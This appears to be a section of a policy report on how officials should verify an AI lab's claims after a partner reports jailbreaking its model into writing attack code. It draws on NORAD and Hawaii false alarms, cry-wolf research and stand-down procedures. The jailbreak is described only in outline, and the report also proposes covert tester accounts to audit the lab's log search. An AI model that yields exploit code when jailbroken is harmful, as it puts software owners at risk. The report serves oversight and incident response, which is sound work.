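A developer can gain from understating a hazard, and sometimes from overstating it, so officials should rely most on claims that someone else can check. In the worked case, a government tester could check two of the lab's three main claims by 15:00. A false alarm does direct damage and may also make officials slower to act on the next warning. Research suggests that this second effect is usually small unless false alarms become routine.

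### Motives in both directions

A developer has reasons to play a hazard down, since a restriction cuts off paying customers and an admission may come up later in a lawsuit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies may resist disclosing advanced abilities for competitive reasons and hesitate to report harm for fear of damaging their reputations. Anthropic's first statement in June left out the exploit code, although nobody has shown that the omission was deliberate.

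Claims that a model is dangerous can also help sell it, because a model that can break into a bank sounds like one that could do a programmer's job. Anthropic described a leap in Mythos Preview's ability both to find flaws and to exploit them, but Epoch AI found good public evidence only for the leap in exploiting them. An alarm about a rival's model might win customers or slow the rival down. In June, Amazon had interests on both sides. It was an investor in Anthropic and sold Fable 5, but it also develops its own models. These interests are not evidence of whether the jailbreak was serious.

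Because the motives conflict, officials can't just assume that every hazard is somewhat worse than the lab admits. They have to ask who gains from each claim. In the worked case, the lab reports that its staff reproduced the partner's result, which is fairly credible because it is awkward for the company. The lab also reports that a rival's model does the same and that no other account has used the jailbreak so far, and both of these claims help it keep its model online.

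Suspicion has a measurable cost. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the chance of a serious hazard stood at 33 per cent after the lab repeated the result, and fell to 10 per cent when the rival's model matched it. Suppose officials think that a lab whose model did beat the rival's would hide this 30 per cent of the time, perhaps by choosing easy tests. A serious hazard would then produce a report of "no advantage" 44 per cent of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) instead of 20 per cent. A harmless jailbreak would produce one 93 per cent of the time. The chance of a serious hazard, given the lab's report, becomes:

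(0.09 × 0.44) / (0.09 × 0.44 + 0.18 × 0.93) ≈ 19 per cent

Officials who trust the lab would put the chance at 10 per cent, which makes a weekend block barely worthwhile. At 19 per cent, the block is clearly worthwhile, but a suspension still isn't. An honest lab therefore has a commercial reason to let outsiders check its work.

### What somebody else could check by 15:00

| Check | What it could confirm in the hour | What it would miss | Position in December 2026 |
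|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers with accounts already set up | The jailbreak works, and the rival's model solves the same programs | Misuse by other customers | Partly in place, through voluntary testing |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Staff ran the tests they describe and reported the failures | Anything staff kept from them | Proposed; no American law requires them |
| Shared logs | The search covered the traffic that the lab says it did | Misuse in wording that nobody thought to search for | No standing arrangement is public |
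| A second lab | Its own model gives the same result | Anything about the first lab's safeguards | Legal terms for sharing exist, but no public one-hour service |
| Protected whistleblowers | Usually nothing, unless someone calls | Most of what happens in the hour | Partly in place in California; a federal line is a proposal |

Government testers are the best of these for the first hour. The lab repeated the partner's result within 25 minutes of the message, and a tester with the exact requests and a working account could probably do it as fast. The comparison with the rival's model, which helps the lab most, is even easier to check because it takes only the 20 programs and an ordinary customer's account. The federal testing centre and the NSA already test models under voluntary arrangements, and CSET describes work by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency to evaluate Anthropic's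 models for nuclear and radiological risks. But the public doesn't know whether anyone at these agencies is on duty on a Friday afternoon.

An evaluator who works inside the lab could watch the tests and would notice if staff ran 60 programs and reported the 20 that looked best. Wasil and colleagues proposed auditors inside AI companies in 2024. However, people who work alongside a company for years can come to see things its way, a problem familiar from banking and accountancy. Rotating the evaluators would help. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already evaluate models for several labs, but evaluating a model before release is different from being present during a scare.

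Nobody outside the company can repeat the log search quickly, and handing over the logs would expose customers' private requests. Officials could make two partial checks without seeing the logs. When the incident lead freezes the logs at 14:10, the lab could send officials a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The code would reveal nothing about customers, but officials could use it later to prove whether the records had changed. A government tester could also use the jailbreak from an account the lab doesn't know about, then see whether the search finds it. The tester should tell the lab who owns the account as soon as the lab reports it, or the check will cause a second scare.

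If a rival lab confirms the result, officials can give that a lot of weight, because the lab would prefer not to admit that its public model writes attack code. A denial would mean much less, since it would serve the lab's interests.

Whistleblowers matter mostly as a deterrent. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. CSET proposes a secure federal line for staff whose company breaks its stated commitments or threatens national security. It cites an open letter from current and former AI company employees, who argued that ordinary protections cover only illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. None of these measures would bring officials new facts by 15:00. A lab could get some of the benefit by letting the engineers who ran the tests read the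 first page, listen to the call and interrupt.

### How air defenders recognised false attacks

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had to tell real attacks from false alarms when a Soviet missile could arrive within half an hour. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into its live warning displays. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that commanders cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack. A later National Security Archive posting suggests it was a closer call than that, reporting that NORAD had concluded an attack was under way within eight minutes of the screens showing 1,400 missiles.

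The next year's alarms came from a faulty chip. NORAD constantly checked its lines by sending other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, records that bomber crews got the order to start their engines in less than two minutes. The alarm lasted 33 minutes.

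Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate, give three reasons why the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong:

- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The first reason depended on the system's design. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor and radars then looked for the missile itself, so one fault was unlikely to cause a false reading in both. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, which they could compare with NORAD's message.

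A lab and its officials can easily mistake repetition for this kind of independence. Several screens showed missiles on 3 June, but they all got the false figures from the same machine at NORAD. In the worked case, a government tester who got attack code for the same three programs would still be relying on the partner's choice of 20 programs. The closest equivalent to a second sensor is evidence from a different source, such as tests on harder programs that officials choose, or the records of a company that was attacked. AI officials have no equivalent of a satellite to detect misuse directly, so they will often have to decide with less evidence than the air defenders had.

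The air defenders also handled alarms in stages, and brought in more senior people only as the evidence grew.

| Stage | Who took part | Times used, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
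| Missile attack conference | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

Of the four cases that reached the third stage, two were the computer errors, one was a decaying rocket body that a radar had misread, and one was a real Soviet launch for troop training. The earlier stages kept thousands of small alarms from getting anywhere near the president, and an AI reporting system that sends every jailbreak to a cabinet secretary has no such filter.

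Labs can learn from two mistakes NORAD made that week. First, it looked for the fault by running its system again in the same configuration, still connected to the other command posts. On 6 June this reproduced the error, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. A safeguard that engineers had installed after the first alarm failed to catch it. Second, NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to others, so its own staff saw clear screens while Strategic Air Command saw missiles on theirs. NORAD later added such a display. The lab can prevent the same confusion if its update log includes an exact copy of what each official has received.

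Hart and Goldwater were reassured that people had caught the error, but they asked whether the same staff could have recognised a real attack that arrived in the middle of the false data. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency misunderstood a drill and sent a real alert to phones and television stations across the state. The alert warned of an incoming ballistic missile and said that this was not a drill. According to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the agency didn't require a second officer to confirm such an alert at the time.

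| Time | What happened | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 am | The agency sends the alert | 0 |
| 8:09 | It tells the governor that the alert is false | 2 |
| 8:20 | It posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook | 13 |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the correction, after a delay he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password | 17 |
| 8:45 | It sends a correction through the alert system | 38 |

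The start time comes from All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018), and most of the other times come from MPR News (2018). The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but took another 36 minutes to send a correction through the same channel. It had no ready procedure for correcting a false alert, so staff had to choose a channel and write the message that morning.

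The alarm made the correction harder to send. Calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's phone lines, and officials could not reach each other because mobile networks were congested, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018), an official at the federal communications regulator, told senators that the delay had made the panic worse.

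Preparing a correction in advance would have taken almost no effort. A lab can write one when it writes its first-page template, leaving blanks for the message number and the sentence that was wrong. It should also assume the ordinary phone lines will be busy when it needs them.

Exercises or tests led to three of these alarms: the simulation in 1979, the attempt to reproduce the fault in June 1980, and the drill in Hawaii. A lab that runs surprise drills with officials therefore needs a label that stays on drill messages when they are forwarded, and a code word that ends the drill at once.

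### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Most of the evidence is about American weather warnings, because so many of them are false alarms, including about three-quarters of tornado warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compares tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). They estimated that, with other factors held constant, ratios one standard deviation higher were associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. But they did not observe whether anybody ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways their model left out.

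For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. In the study's model, the odds that people had protected themselves were about 18 per cent lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher. But people's own impressions of how often false alarms happened made no difference. Nearly two-thirds thought there were few or none in their area, though in most areas more than half the warnings were false. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample took part, which is another reason for caution.

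A later, larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. This result may not hold where warnings are accurate. The average ratio in the sample was about 87 per cent, and roughly 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. If false alarms do make people less likely to act, the effect may already have reached its limit for most participants.

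In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested experimentally whether false alarms make people less likely to follow advice. Students played the manager of a firm that salts icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was above 20 per cent. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that when the most cautious version gave 38 false alarms instead of 29, students followed the advice less and made worse decisions. The researchers called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor".

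Raising the threshold for advice slightly to avoid false alarms made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions either. Decisions were worse when the advice produced very few false alarms, probably because the computer then missed real frosts. Telling the students the probability of frost worked better. It saved them about $59 a night when the advice was set at the right level, while raising the threshold to 30 per cent saved about $16, a difference that could be chance. A lab worried about false alarms should therefore include a probability in its warning before it considers staying silent.

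All these people were students or members of the public. The closest evidence on experts comes from *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), which examined 497 automatic warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, at five American control centres. About 47 per cent were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to miss them. Controllers had often acted before the warning sounded.

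Expertise alone doesn't explain this, because nurses are experts too, and according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, they sometimes ignore alarms or wrongly switch them off. In intensive care, 86 to 99.5 per cent of patient-monitor alarms are false, and a nurse may face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Controllers face far fewer alarms and can check each one against the radar.

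Like the controllers, officials in a capability scare are unlikely to be exhausted by alarms, since they might hear only a few serious ones a year unless labs start reporting every jailbreak. But controllers can check an alarm against the radar. Without testers of their own, officials will judge the next warning largely by what they remember of the last one, and they will remember which company sent it. No researcher seems to have studied repeated warnings to a handful of senior officials, so the size of this effect is a guess.

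### What the lost attention is worth

A rough calculation suggests when that guess matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a real hazard in the next year, and that one false alarm now makes officials 5 percentage points less likely to act on it in time. If acting would avoid 60 units of harm, the lost attention costs:

0.20 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.6 units

That cost arises only if the alarm proves false, but at low probabilities it usually will. Adding it to the illustrative costs used earlier changes the probability at which each step becomes worthwhile:

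| Step | Needed before | Needed with the cost of lost attention |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the makers of similar software | 5% | 8% |
| Block attack-code requests for the weekend | 8% | 9% |
| Suspend the model for everyone | 56% | 56% |

Lost attention hardly affects the case for a suspension, because the suspension itself does much more direct damage. It matters most for quiet warnings, which officials may send too often because such warnings seem almost harmless. At 10 per cent, the warning and the block in the worked case are both still worthwhile, but only narrowly.

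### What the public hears

Officials read the news, and reporters call ministers and cabinet secretaries. A lab's public statement therefore reaches the people the lab is briefing, sometimes before the briefing does.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention teaches six principles for speaking in a crisis: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first and being right conflict in a capability scare, and a reasonable way to satisfy both is to issue a provisional statement that says when the next one will come. "Promote action" is easy to neglect. It might mean telling customers to install an update, or telling them they don't need to do anything.

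Experimental evidence also supports disclosing bad news before somebody else does. In an experiment published in 1993 by the psychologist Kipling Williams and two colleagues, students read or heard a mock criminal trial. Damaging evidence about the defendant hurt his case less when his own lawyer raised it first than when only the prosecutor raised it, apparently because the lawyer seemed more credible. Students judging a trial are very different from officials judging a lab, and the evidence in the experiment was certain to come out. The same was true of the exploit code in June, because Amazon's report was already in Washington. A lab gains little by leaving out a damaging fact it knows officials already have.

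Public and private statements can differ in detail but shouldn't contradict each other. In November 1979, American newspapers reported that no one had notified top officials of the false alert because it wasn't urgent enough. The story was presumably meant to reassure, but it alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, especially because the American leadership had apparently not known. He wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown proposed to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the system with as little publicity as possible. That can work for a military command, but it is risky for a company when the government officials, customers and rivals it deals with all talk to the same journalists.

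CSET suggests government officials might want temporary ambiguity about what the most advanced models can do, but warns that too much secrecy breeds mistrust abroad. A lab can agree to say less in public for a few days, but it shouldn't agree to say anything false. It should send officials the exact text of any statement before publishing it.

Old marketing also counts as a public statement. If a company told customers in the spring that its model was a leap forward in hacking, officials will find it hard to believe the company when it says in June that the model does nothing unusual. The duty officer should have those marketing claims to hand and be ready to explain why they differ from what the company is saying now.

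### Standing down

A scare needs a formal end, or different offices will go on acting on different versions of it. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's standing procedure was to prepare its airborne command post whenever such a conference met, so the plane took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was happening. A stand-down should have its own name and format, and should not trigger any emergency action.

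The lab shouldn't declare it, since it has the most to gain from an early finish. Nor should the official who ordered a restriction be the only judge of whether it was necessary. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding, and found nobody who disagreed, although they noted that hardly anyone had studied the question. For AI the steps could be:

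1. The lab proposes a stand-down and lists its evidence against the line on its first page headed "What would change the assessment".
2. Government testers check at least the claim that matters most, using some tests of their own.
3. The lead agency's duty officer declares the stand-down, and records any tester's dissent.
4. Whoever imposed each restriction lifts it, or gives a reason for keeping it.
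5. The lead agency sends the message to everyone who received the alarm, by the same channel, and logs who has confirmed.

The standard of proof can follow from the decision rule, which is that officials should lift a restriction once the chance of serious harm is too low to justify the restriction's burden. If testers can't agree, the restriction still ends on its expiry date unless an official renews it.

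In the worked case, suppose officials asked for the weekend block on Friday and it was running by 15:30. The lab finished its search at 15:35 and found only the partner's account and one that belonged to a government tester. On Saturday, government testers tried 30 harder programs of their own choosing, and neither the lab's model nor the rival's solved any. If a seriously dangerous model had a 30 per cent chance of showing no advantage on those programs, and a harmless one a 90 per cent chance, the probability of a serious hazard falls from 10 per cent to:

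(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 4 per cent

That is too low to justify either the block or the warning to software makers. The message could then read:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Heading | STAND-DOWN. Message 9, Sunday, 16:00 Eastern time. Replaces messages 1 to 8 |
| Declared by | The lead agency's duty officer, with a name and direct number |
| The original report | On Friday a partner company reported that its testers had jailbroken the model and got working attack code for 3 of 20 test programs. The report was accurate, and the partner was right to send it |
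| Reason | The jailbroken model did no better than a rival's public model on any program tested |
| Evidence | Government testers got the same results from both models, then tried 30 harder programs, which neither solved. The lab searched all customer traffic from Tuesday's release to Friday afternoon and found no use outside the tests |
| Likelihood | The chance of serious harm is remote (about 4 per cent). On Friday the estimate was about 10 per cent |
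| Confidence | Moderate, because government testers chose the harder programs but had only a day |
| Still unknown | Whether anyone used the method in different wording, and whether the model could solve a small share of harder programs |
| Restrictions | The block on attack-code requests ends at 18:00. A new filter against the reported method stays in place |
| What would reopen the case | Another account using the method, or working code for a program that rival models cannot solve |
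| Send to | Everyone who received any earlier message. Confirm receipt by 16:20 |

The "still unknown" line is needed because 30 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that could solve 1 in 20 of the harder programs would fail on all 30 about 21 per cent of the time (0.95³⁰).

The line about the original report protects the partner. Trainor and colleagues found that people mean different things by "false alarm". About 41 per cent of interviewees described an event that didn't happen as predicted, and 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have issued. They also note that American forecasters have no routine way to tell the public that a warning was false, or why. An official who hears only "false alarm" on Sunday may conclude that the testers were careless, and the partner may hesitate before reporting the next jailbreak.
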